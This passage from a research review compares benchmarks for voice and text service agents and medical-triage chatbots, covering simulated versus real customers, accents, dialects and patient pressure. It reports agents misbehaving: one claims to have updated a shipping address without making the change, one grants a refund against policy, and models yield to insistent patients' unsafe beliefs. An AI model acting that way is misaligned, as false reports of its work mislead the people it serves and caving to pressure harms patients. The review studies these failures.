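|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made the error | 9 | 5 |

Identity checks were the main obstacle in both groups. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them, and in realistic audio some stopped responding after several failed attempts. Better speech recognition would have fixed at most 26 of the 91 calls, and probably fewer, because an agent that got past the identity check could still have made a mistake later. In one call, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call, so a real customer would not have known that the parcel was still going to the old address.

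The simulated caller caused 14 of the 91 failures, so some failures counted against agents were not their fault. Artificial Analysis' version 2.0 of the test discards and reruns calls in which the caller contradicts its instructions. The firm has also added a test in which an agent phones a customer of a clinic, garage or hotel to collect one missing detail, such as a code or the name of a medication. The agent passes only if it records the detail correctly in normal audio, again with heavy line noise and again with heavy speech effects.

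Poor timing can also spoil a call. In one example, a customer interrupted to say "Jigsaw first", and Google's agent stopped talking and stayed silent for five seconds. xAI's agent interrupted callers about 84 times per 100 turns. OpenAI's agent answered promptly but ignored only 6% of the murmurs, coughs and remarks meant for someone else. An agent that took "mm-hmm" as consent to change a record could do real harm.

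### Hesitations in recorded speech

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of people because a synthesizer that reads out "um" may not hesitate as a person does. The 100 recordings come from 12 people, including non-native speakers with Korean and Russian backgrounds. Most spoke into ordinary built-in microphones, some with mild background noise. They acted out requests that required one or more tool calls, and their speech contained fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts or self-corrections.

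The six systems completed between 41% and 60% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed the most. Self-corrections were especially hard. If a caller asks for a flight "to New York—actually, wait... make that Boston", the agent has to discard the first city before it books. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of these requests and a system built from separate speech and text models completed 18%, although each figure is based on about 20 recordings.

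Some agents act before the caller has finished speaking. Grok made its first tool call too early in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-Realtime. An early search is harmless and saves time, but an agent that books too early could book a trip to the wrong city.

The recordings make the speech more realistic but the conversation less realistic, because each test consists of one recorded request and the speaker can't answer a question or correct a misheard city. The speakers were also acting out scenarios, and people whose flights have really been cancelled may hesitate differently. Even so, the low scores show that synthetic voices aren't the only cause of the weaknesses seen in τ-Voice.

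### Pipelines and speech-to-speech models

The three agents in τ-Voice are speech-to-speech models, which process sound directly. Many businesses instead use a pipeline, in which one model turns speech into text, a language model decides what to do, and a third model reads the reply aloud. EVA-Bench, by researchers at the business software company ServiceNow, compares seven pipelines, three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids. Its 213 scenarios cover airline customers, staff services in healthcare and computer support.

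Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 scenarios with a French-accented caller, with café noise and with both. The pipelines' task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points with the accent, 10 with the noise and 19 with both. The speech-to-speech models had no significant loss of accuracy with the accent, and their completion rate fell by about four points with the noise and at most five with both. In a pipeline, the language model receives only the transcript, so it can't check the audio when a letter is wrong. The seven pipelines' success rates correlated strongly (0.93) with how accurately they transcribed names, dates and codes.

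GPT-Realtime-1.5 had no significant loss with EVA-Bench's French voice but lost 11 points with the varied voices in τ-Voice's retail tasks, so speech-to-speech models may not handle accents well in general. One synthetic French speaker can't represent callers from Dhaka or Sichuan, and Bogavelli and colleagues note that EVA-Bench's accented voice also differs from the standard one in other ways. EVA-Bench's simulated callers rarely interrupt, so it tests turn-taking less heavily than τ-Voice does.

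EVA-Bench also checks what the caller hears. A caller who writes down a wrong confirmation code can't tell it is wrong until it fails. GPT-Realtime-1.5 reached the right end state in 74% of clean calls, but it also followed the policy, kept to the facts and pronounced details such as codes and amounts correctly in only 47%. Its estimated chance of meeting all these requirements in five out of five calls was 28%.

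### Accents and fair access to service

xAI's and Google's agents scored 48% and 45% in clean retail calls, but 30% and 44% with the more varied voices. A company that tested only American voices might choose xAI's agent, which would then fail callers with strong accents far more often than the test suggested. Those callers would have to repeat themselves, wait for a human worker or give up. Some could switch to typed chat, which removes the accent though not the dialect, but people who phone because they can't easily read or type could not.

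The evidence is strong enough to justify a separate accent test for every voice agent, but too weak to predict how much worse a particular group will fare. The accent figures for τ-Voice come from models that newer ones have since outperformed, and Artificial Analysis breaks its current scores down by domain, not by the caller's voice. Its version 2.0 uses only two caller voices, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent will work well for people who sound different. None of the three tests measures how agents serve people with speech impairments, whom Ray and colleagues name among those at risk.

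The results described here are also all for English. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) announced only on 2 December that ServiceNow had extended its test to other languages. Real calls may be harder than the simulated ones in some respects, since Ray and colleagues describe their simulated caller as more patient than real users and as having a perfect memory, and the tools in their test respond instantly.

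Sierra sells service agents, so it has a commercial interest in how businesses judge them. But it has published the code and the recorded conversations, and Artificial Analysis got similar scores for the older models, which suggests that the low results of early 2026 were not specific to Sierra's runs.

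## Real people in place of simulated customers

Nearly all the results so far depend on how well a language model imitates a customer. In 2026, two research groups tested this by giving τ-bench's hidden instructions to people, who typed to the agent in place of the simulated customer. The groups kept the automatic scoring, so they could compare how well an agent did with people and with simulated customers.

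In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Each participant read the instruction in a side panel, played the customer, typed a stop command when the matter seemed finished, and filled in a survey about the agent. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation.

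### How people wrote to the agent

People were terser and less polite than the models. The table compares them with GPT-4o, which many earlier tests used as the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression, such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
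| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also gave out details more gradually. In one task, a participant played Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, the participant tried a customer number, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. When GPT-4o played the customer, it gave the same name and ZIP code in full sentences, the agent found the order at once, and the conversation took three customer messages instead of eight. The terse format may have caused the failed lookup, or the agent may have made a mistake that time. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, differed from people even more. It put an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, into each message, while people put in 2.6.

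When something went wrong, people tended to become blunt, while the models tended to stay accommodating. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. When the agent pulled up a different trip, the human participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add bags to the wrong booking. The transcript shows that the participant had supplied the wrong reservation number, although Zhou and colleagues present the exchange as a reaction to the agent's error. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), who re-analysed 483 of the human conversations in *CUEing User Simulators*, print what appears to be the same exchange and attribute the failure to the customer.

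The counts of reactions have a related weakness, because they come from matching words and phrases in all the customer's messages, not only in those that follow a mistake. They are good evidence that people are less accommodating overall, but weaker evidence of how people respond to a particular error.

### Success with people and with simulators

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks when real people acted as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, completing up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four specially trained models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty following a complicated role.

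The researchers argue that simulated customers create an "easy mode" by volunteering information and never losing patience. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the human participants also made mistakes. Kantharuban and Mueller had a language model attribute each failure to the agent, the customer or the test software, and a researcher checked samples of the labels. Customers caused 21% of the failures in conversations with people. Excluding failures caused by customers or software raised the agent's success rate from 61% to 75%. These figures imply that the agent caused about half of the failures and the test software about a quarter, for example by cutting off long conversations. The 75% is a fairer measure of the agent's competence, but 61% is closer to what a business would experience, since it still has to help customers who give the wrong booking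 number.

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compare the rate among people (H) with the rate for the model (M):

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages such scores with measures of how well the model reproduces people's success rates and survey answers. Groups of participants compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

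A high score on such an index doesn't guarantee a sound test. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a separate team gave simulated users ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Measures adapted from the index detected none of them. The users were building things like websites and games, so the measures may do better in customer service. But averages of word use and message length are unlikely to reveal that a customer has accepted the wrong refund.

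### Calibration error

The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tested whether simulated customers predict which tasks an agent will find hard with people. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these tasks with the same agent.

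Calibration error is the average gap between an agent's success with simulated users and its success with real people on tasks of similar difficulty:

calibration error = the sum over difficulty levels of w × |success with people − success with simulated users|,

where w is the share of the human conversations at that level. Suppose half the conversations concern hard tasks and half concern easy ones. With simulated customers, the agent completes 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones. With people, it completes 40% and 60%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 percentage points, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

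The results with American participants were similar. The agent completed 45.2% of their tasks, not far below the 50.0% with simulated customers, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ = 33%), and the researchers would then class the task as impossible. On further attempts, the agent would probably succeed more than 0% of the time, whoever played the customer. Likewise, an agent that succeeded five times out of five would tend to do worse on later attempts at the same task. Seshadri and colleagues do not report a second set of runs with the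 original simulated customer, which would have shown how much of the 15.1 points is due to chance.

Groups of people also differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by their average success across all the simulators and found a calibration error of about 8 points between groups of participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o predicted an agent's success fairly well, with errors of about 8 and 10 points, although neither wrote much like a person.

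### Dialect, age and country

For the American part of their study, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. The table gives the agent's success rate with each group.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
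| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Their estimate implies that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap widened with age, from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest. The size of the 19-point gap is uncertain because only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over took part, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups.

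The 50.0% success rate with simulated customers was almost exactly right for one group of real people but nearly 11 points too high for the other, speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that relied on it would not learn that these customers were getting worse service. The agent chose the right write action but filled in wrong details in 39.0% of their conversations, against 25.2% for the first group. In a real shop, those customers might receive the wrong item or a refund to the wrong card.

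Dialect may not be the whole cause, because the groups also differed in race. The study left out people who said they mixed the two dialects, and Seshadri and colleagues don't measure how much of either dialect appeared in the typed messages, which were nearly identical in average length and politeness. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a way to isolate the effect of wording. The researchers used software to rewrite the same shopping questions in five English dialects, sent them to Amazon's assistant Rufus, and checked the answers for errors and signs of uncertainty. This keeps the request constant, though real speakers may phrase their questions differently from the software.

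Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18–34, the agent's success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 40 people per country, the study could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

### Why the studies disagree about hard tasks

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make agents look too good. In both their study and the one by Seshadri and colleagues, agents succeeded somewhat more often on average with simulated customers than with people. But Seshadri and colleagues found that the hardest tasks looked harder with simulated customers. Several differences in study design could explain the disagreement about hard tasks.

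The studies tested different agents on different samples. GPT-4o is much weaker than GPT-5.2, and the finding about the hardest tasks rests on only three shop tasks, so one unusual task could change it a lot. The studies also handled careless participants differently. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 review each conversation and discarded those where the participant hadn't followed the instructions well enough. This may help explain why customers caused only 21% of the failures in their data, while Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the 45 failed human conversations they examined. Different definitions of blame probably contributed too.

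Errors in τ-bench's answer key, which affect nearly half of the airline tasks, could also distort the comparison. If an instruction is ambiguous, a simulated customer may interpret it the same way in every run and fail each time. People will interpret it differently from one another, and some will happen to match the answer key. A faulty task would then look impossible with simulated customers but only hard with people. Neither group tested this explanation.

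The choice of model to play the customer matters at least as much. Kantharuban and Mueller used three models as customers for a GPT-5.2 agent, without giving them any special personality. The agent's success rate was 61% with people, 70% with GPT-5.4 Mini, and 40% with both Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B. Because simulated customers can make the agent look either better or worse than it is, a developer can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points from each.

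### Failed conversations that people judged successful

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and 33% of the officially passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The official result was also almost unrelated to how efficient, smooth or human-like they found the agent.

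Some of these disagreements arise because customers can't see the records. Kantharuban and Mueller describe a customer who wanted to exchange white earbuds for blue ones that cost the same or less. Several blue models qualified, but the agent presented one as if it were the only choice. The customer accepted it and received a refund of $30.18. The task counted as a failure because the agent had ordered the wrong model, but the customer could not have learned from the conversation that there were others.

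In other cases the customer is satisfied at the company's expense. Another customer said that the airline had cancelled a flight, and the agent refunded $124 without checking, which broke the policy because the booking did not qualify for a refund. That customer would have good reason to call the conversation a success.

A third possibility is that the agent did nothing wrong and the answer key was faulty or too narrow. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many of the disputed failures fall into each category, but the other re-analysis allows a rough estimate. If the agent caused about half of all failures, and participants judged only 29.4% of all failures unsuccessful, then at least a fifth of all failures were agent errors in conversations that participants considered successful. Measuring only customer satisfaction would not reveal those errors.

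The official passes that displeased participants also probably include some correct refusals. Participants could answer in the survey that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. Of the conversations with that answer, 81% were official passes, and refusing was probably correct in most of those. An airline needs to know whether a customer who was refused a refund should have received it, and it can't tell from a pass mark or a satisfaction score alone.

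Language models' ratings are no substitute for the participants' own. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent's human-likeness more than one step higher than the participants did on a three-step scale, but rated task completion slightly lower.

### Prompting simulators to behave more like people

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulated customer with better instructions. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this version with the standard one on 50 tasks.

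| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages suggesting a different approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |

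The model became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it became too uncertain, and it expressed less emotion despite instructions to show frustration. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The test was small, and the researchers don't conclude that prompting can never work.

Smaller changes also had mixed effects. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite expressions at most once or twice per conversation. Calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same approach increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 points. Chance may explain some of these shifts, because each task's difficulty level depends on only five runs, and 11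 of the 18 tasks changed level after the politeness instruction.

Kantharuban and Mueller found that making a simulated customer more convincing could make it a worse test. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, an existing method that generates written personas made the simulation much harder to tell apart from a person. But the agent's success rate fell from 70% to 39%, further from its 61% rate with people, and the simulated customer now caused more than half of the failures. The researchers' own method, which turns recorded conversations into instructions for the simulator, also made the customer more lifelike but kept the success rate at 70%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, their method raised the rate from 40% to 73%, which is closer to the rate with people but too high.

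### What paid participants leave out

The participants represent real customers better than a language model does, but they were still acting. They had not lost a parcel or missed a flight, and a wrong refund cost them nothing. They may have been more patient than real customers, or less careful in checking details, so the success rate with actual customers could be higher or lower than 63.6%.

The instructions also removed some ordinary difficulties. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues opened the conversation with an email address the researchers had supplied, so they were unlikely to forget which one they had used for their account. In the other study, GPT-5's quality check probably removed some useful conversations along with the careless ones, because a confused customer can look much like a participant who isn't trying. One of the researchers reviewed 51 conversations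 by hand and approved 40, six of which GPT-5 had rejected.

Participants with an assigned goal also can't show when a real customer would give up. Chen (2026) makes this objection in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* and tests simulated customers against real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. For the main comparison, Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at set points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, against 13.5% of the simulated ones. For eventual buyers, the simulation was almost exactly right. Telling the model that it could lose interest made its messages more reluctant in general, but they still didn't distinguish well between buyers and non-buyers.

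Service differs from sales because someone with a cancelled flight needs an answer and can't just lose interest. The finding matters most where the customer has an alternative, such as phoning or giving up on a small refund. Tests with assigned goals will tend to underestimate how many people choose those alternatives.

The customer's interests can also conflict with the company's, a conflict that τ-bench covers only when a policy forbids a request. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of 290 people. In some conversations, the person negotiated a salary with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent could sell a more expensive product by not mentioning that it was unsuitable.

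In the simulated salary negotiations, the simulated person's personality influenced the results most. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it revealed some of its reasoning. When the agent did this in the sales scenario, an AI judge rated it more truthful, but the people talking to it rated it less truthful. They may have been reacting to the motives they could now see.

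If simulations exaggerate the effect of personality, tests such as τ-Trait may overstate how much an impatient or sceptical customer lowers an agent's success. The evidence that they exaggerate it is weak, because only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, five of them in the sales scenario, and Cohen and colleagues' method doesn't provide tests of statistical significance. Researchers could make a better comparison by recruiting enough disagreeable people and giving them the same service tasks as the simulated customers.

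## Altered patient messages and simulated patients

Patients differ in how they write as well as in what is wrong with them. To isolate the effect of the writing, researchers can reword a patient's message without changing its medical facts and check whether an AI system's advice changes. The main danger is under-triage, or advising less urgent care than the patient needs.

### Nine ways to rewrite a message

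In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) started with 61 cancer cases generated by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They excluded illnesses that depend on the patient's sex, such as ovarian cancer. They then made nine new versions of each message. Simple text rules added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, made the wording hesitant or dramatic, and swapped or removed words that showed the patient's gender.

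GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get further care, such as a test.

Models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers measured how much more often advice changed after a rewrite than after asking again. If asking again changed the advice in 10% of cases and a rewrite changed it in 17%, the effect would be 7 percentage points. The table shows the effects on advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only cases where clinicians had supplied a correct answer.

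| Rewrite | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
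| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Dramatic wording did the most harm. Among 1,000 patients who wrote that way, the models would wrongly tell about 59 more to manage at home. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but they hardly made the models more likely to recommend staying at home. Gourabathina and colleagues note that overall accuracy did not change, so improvements elsewhere must have offset these errors.

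After most rewrites, the models were more likely to drop a correct recommendation to see a clinician for women than for men, and with extra spaces they made about 7% more errors for women. The researchers also removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The models again gave different advice to patients they guessed were women than to those they guessed were men. This suggests one way wording could lead to under-triage. A model may pick up cues about who is writing, and those cues may affect its advice even when they are medically irrelevant. The experiment shows that the guesses and the advice are related, but not that one causes the other.

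In a further test, the four models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, and their accuracy fell by about 7% when the cases were rewritten. The drop was almost the same whether a model interviewed a simulated patient (7.6%) or read the whole case at once (7.5%).

Llama 3 8B may have altered some medical facts when it made messages more dramatic. The researchers checked its rewrites by hand, but small changes in urgency are easy to miss. Such errors can't explain the results for extra spaces or lower-case letters, which leave every word in place. Llama 3 8B also classified the answers, which the researchers list as a limitation.

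### Plain rewording with newer models

Those four models are now old, and newer ones seem less sensitive to ordinary changes in wording. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 60 cases from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The original messages list symptoms and history under headings and ask for one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Fraile Navarro's team tried to put the same facts into words a patient might use. A physician compared all 60 rewrites with the originals and found that eight had changed the content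 or the urgency, so the team replaced them.

The table gives the share of answers within the range that physicians considered acceptable.

| Wording of the message | Answer as one letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, under headings | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Patient-style wording raised accuracy by nearly three points when the model chose a lettered answer and lowered it by about two when the model wrote its own answer. Neither change suggests that wording has a strong effect.

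The form of the answer mattered more, especially in the four cases that were clearly emergencies. With patient-style wording, under-triage was 21% for letter answers and 50% for free-text answers. But every free-text answer in that 50% told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "now". Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further check, such as a home measurement, gave a bad result, but a test with a single message can't show what the patient would have reported back.

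These results do not show that current models ignore style. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test dramatic wording or stray spaces, and their patients still supplied every fact, including laboratory values in half the cases.

Current models also under-triage some patients whose messages are complete. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, although 97% of all their errors were in the cautious direction. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory questions and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%. A tester who tries only difficult messages could therefore blame the wording for errors the model would have made anyway.

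### One chest-pain complaint told in two ways

Real patients who ramble often also leave things out. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman writes that she has had a tight pressure in the middle of her chest for half an hour while sitting down. It spreads to her left arm, she is sweating, and she takes tablets for high blood pressure. The agent should tell her to call an ambulance at once.

Suppose the same woman writes instead that her chest feels "a bit funny", probably from her daughter's curry or the boxes she carried upstairs this morning. She says that she is fine and that her husband thinks it's nothing, and she asks which antacid to buy. *DischargeBench* (2026) includes a simulated patient of this type, a "minimizer" who shows no distress even when describing distressing symptoms.

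Nothing in her second message is false, but it lacks nearly every fact that made the first one alarming. To reach the same advice, the agent has to ask:

- whether she has the feeling now, when it started, and whether it came on at rest;
- whether it feels like pressure or tightness, and whether it spreads to the arm, jaw or back;
- whether she is sweating, breathless, sick or faint;
- whether she has heart disease, high blood pressure or diabetes, whether she smokes, and what medicines she takes.

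The agent should send her for emergency help as soon as she replies that she has had a tight pressure for half an hour and still has it, even if it hasn't finished the list. If the feeling has gone, the remaining answers help to decide how soon she needs to see someone. In the cases by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the correct advice for new chest pain on exertion is to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, while the correct advice for sudden tearing pain that spreads to the back is to go to the emergency department. An agent that accepts the boxes as the explanation and never asks whether the pain is there at rest could choose the slower option for a woman who is having a heart attack.

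### Reassurance from family and friends

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of remarks like the husband's by running each of their 60 cases in 16 versions, half of which mentioned that family or friends had made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two levels of urgency, these remarks raised the share of responses with shifted advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifts that followed such a remark stayed within the range physicians accepted.

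Reassurance did no measurable harm when the correct answer was clear and the patient needed care within two days or sooner. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13.4% of these messages with reassurance and 17.9% without it. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists no under-triage in the clear heart cases, which include new chest pain on exertion. A husband's opinion therefore seems unlikely to mislead the system when the patient also describes her symptoms fully, and the greater risk is that she repeats his opinion instead of describing them.

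The study is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure is based on 64 responses about only two illnesses, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The required answer format may have contributed to the errors. In a similar asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

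### Patients who are vague, secretive or untruthful

A simulated patient can answer questions, so it can test whether a model finds the missing facts. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) had five models interview patients played by Claude Opus 4.5 and then make a diagnosis. They used 85 cases from practical exams for medical students and wrote a script for each that specified, for example, which facts the patient should hide. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, judged whether the diagnosis was correct. The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and the table averages their results.

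| Patient's behaviour | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% |
| Incoherent | 81.2% |
| Vague | 79.5% |
| Occasionally contradictory | 75.8% |
| Impatient | 72.2% |
| Withholds facts | 68.9% |
| Denies findings | 68.5% |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5% |

Unclear speech did no harm, because patients who spoke unclearly still gave as much information as cooperative ones. Incoherent patients revealed slightly more, since they talked so much. But according to *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, diagnosed less accurately when patients disclosed less, and less accurately still when their language was also unclear.

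When patients withheld facts, scores fell by about ten points, and the models' typical error was not asking about those facts. In one case, a patient who bled after having a tooth removed did not mention her bruising, swollen joints or family history. The models concluded that the extraction had caused the bleeding, which was reasonable given what they knew, and missed haemophilia. Luo and colleagues found that models that asked 17 or 18 questions generally recovered more of the hidden information than those that asked about ten.

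Asking more questions helped less when patients invented symptoms. In one case, a patient was having a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic haloperidol but also made up a headache and a stiff neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines, learned about the haloperidol, and got the diagnosis right. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not ask about medicines.

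The ten-point loss from withheld information matters more for an ordinary health service than the 22-point loss from invented information. Luo and colleagues cite a survey in which 60–81% of patients admitted withholding relevant information from a clinician. However, the scripts in their study are extreme, and a patient who was merely reluctant lowered accuracy by less than three points.

### False claims and contradictions in recorded consultations

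Patients also say things that can't be right, without meaning to mislead anyone. For *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) collected 692 English and Chinese consultations, some real and some acted, in which a patient contradicted herself, made a false medical claim, diagnosed herself or resisted care. Each model tested wrote the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and two people checked each one.

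Failures were rare. Llama 3.1 8B failed 68 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times and GPT-5 twice, both times on a contradiction. GPT-4o may have missed subtle failures, so the true counts could be higher.

The models did worse when Li and colleagues edited dialogues to make the problem sharper. The idea came from a real consultation in which a patient with diabetes said that her blood sugar was "under control" at 800, far above normal. In 50 dialogues with abnormal measurements, GPT-4 failed to challenge the patient's belief 31 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nine times and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice. The models usually erred by falsely reassuring the patient or moving on to another subject. In dialogues with edited contradictions, GPT-5 failed 24 times and GPT-4 78 times, typically by accepting one of the two conflicting statements without asking which was true.

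When a simulated patient continued the conversation after each of 189 failed replies, the models corrected themselves in only four cases. A patient therefore can't rely on the agent to notice later that it accepted an incorrect number.

### Patients who insist

Models are much less reliable when a patient keeps pressing them to agree. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) uses 600 written conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, such as that it is fine to take two products that both contain acetaminophen (paracetamol). The patient first asks about the belief, then appeals to her own experience, to friends, and to articles or videos, and finally demands that the model agree. A physician checked the safe answer for every case. A language model judged the replies of 20 models, and its judgments largely matched those of two people on a sample of 100 conversations.

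The models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of replies to the opening question and in 75.7% of replies to the final demand. Most of the increase came when the patient cited her own experience in her second message, after which unsafe agreement reached 58.5%. The models could therefore usually give the safe answer but did not keep to it under pressure. They did worst with patients who played down symptoms or resisted seeking care, so this kind of pressure leads directly to under-triage. The woman with chest pain might get unsafe agreement just by adding that she has had the feeling before and an antacid cured it.

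The average exaggerates the risk with the best current systems, because many of the 20 models were small or old. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of replies, but it gave at least one such reply in half of its conversations. The judge counted a reply that supported the belief as unsafe even if it added warnings, which some patients might have heeded. The patient's messages were also fixed in advance, so no explanation could change her mind.

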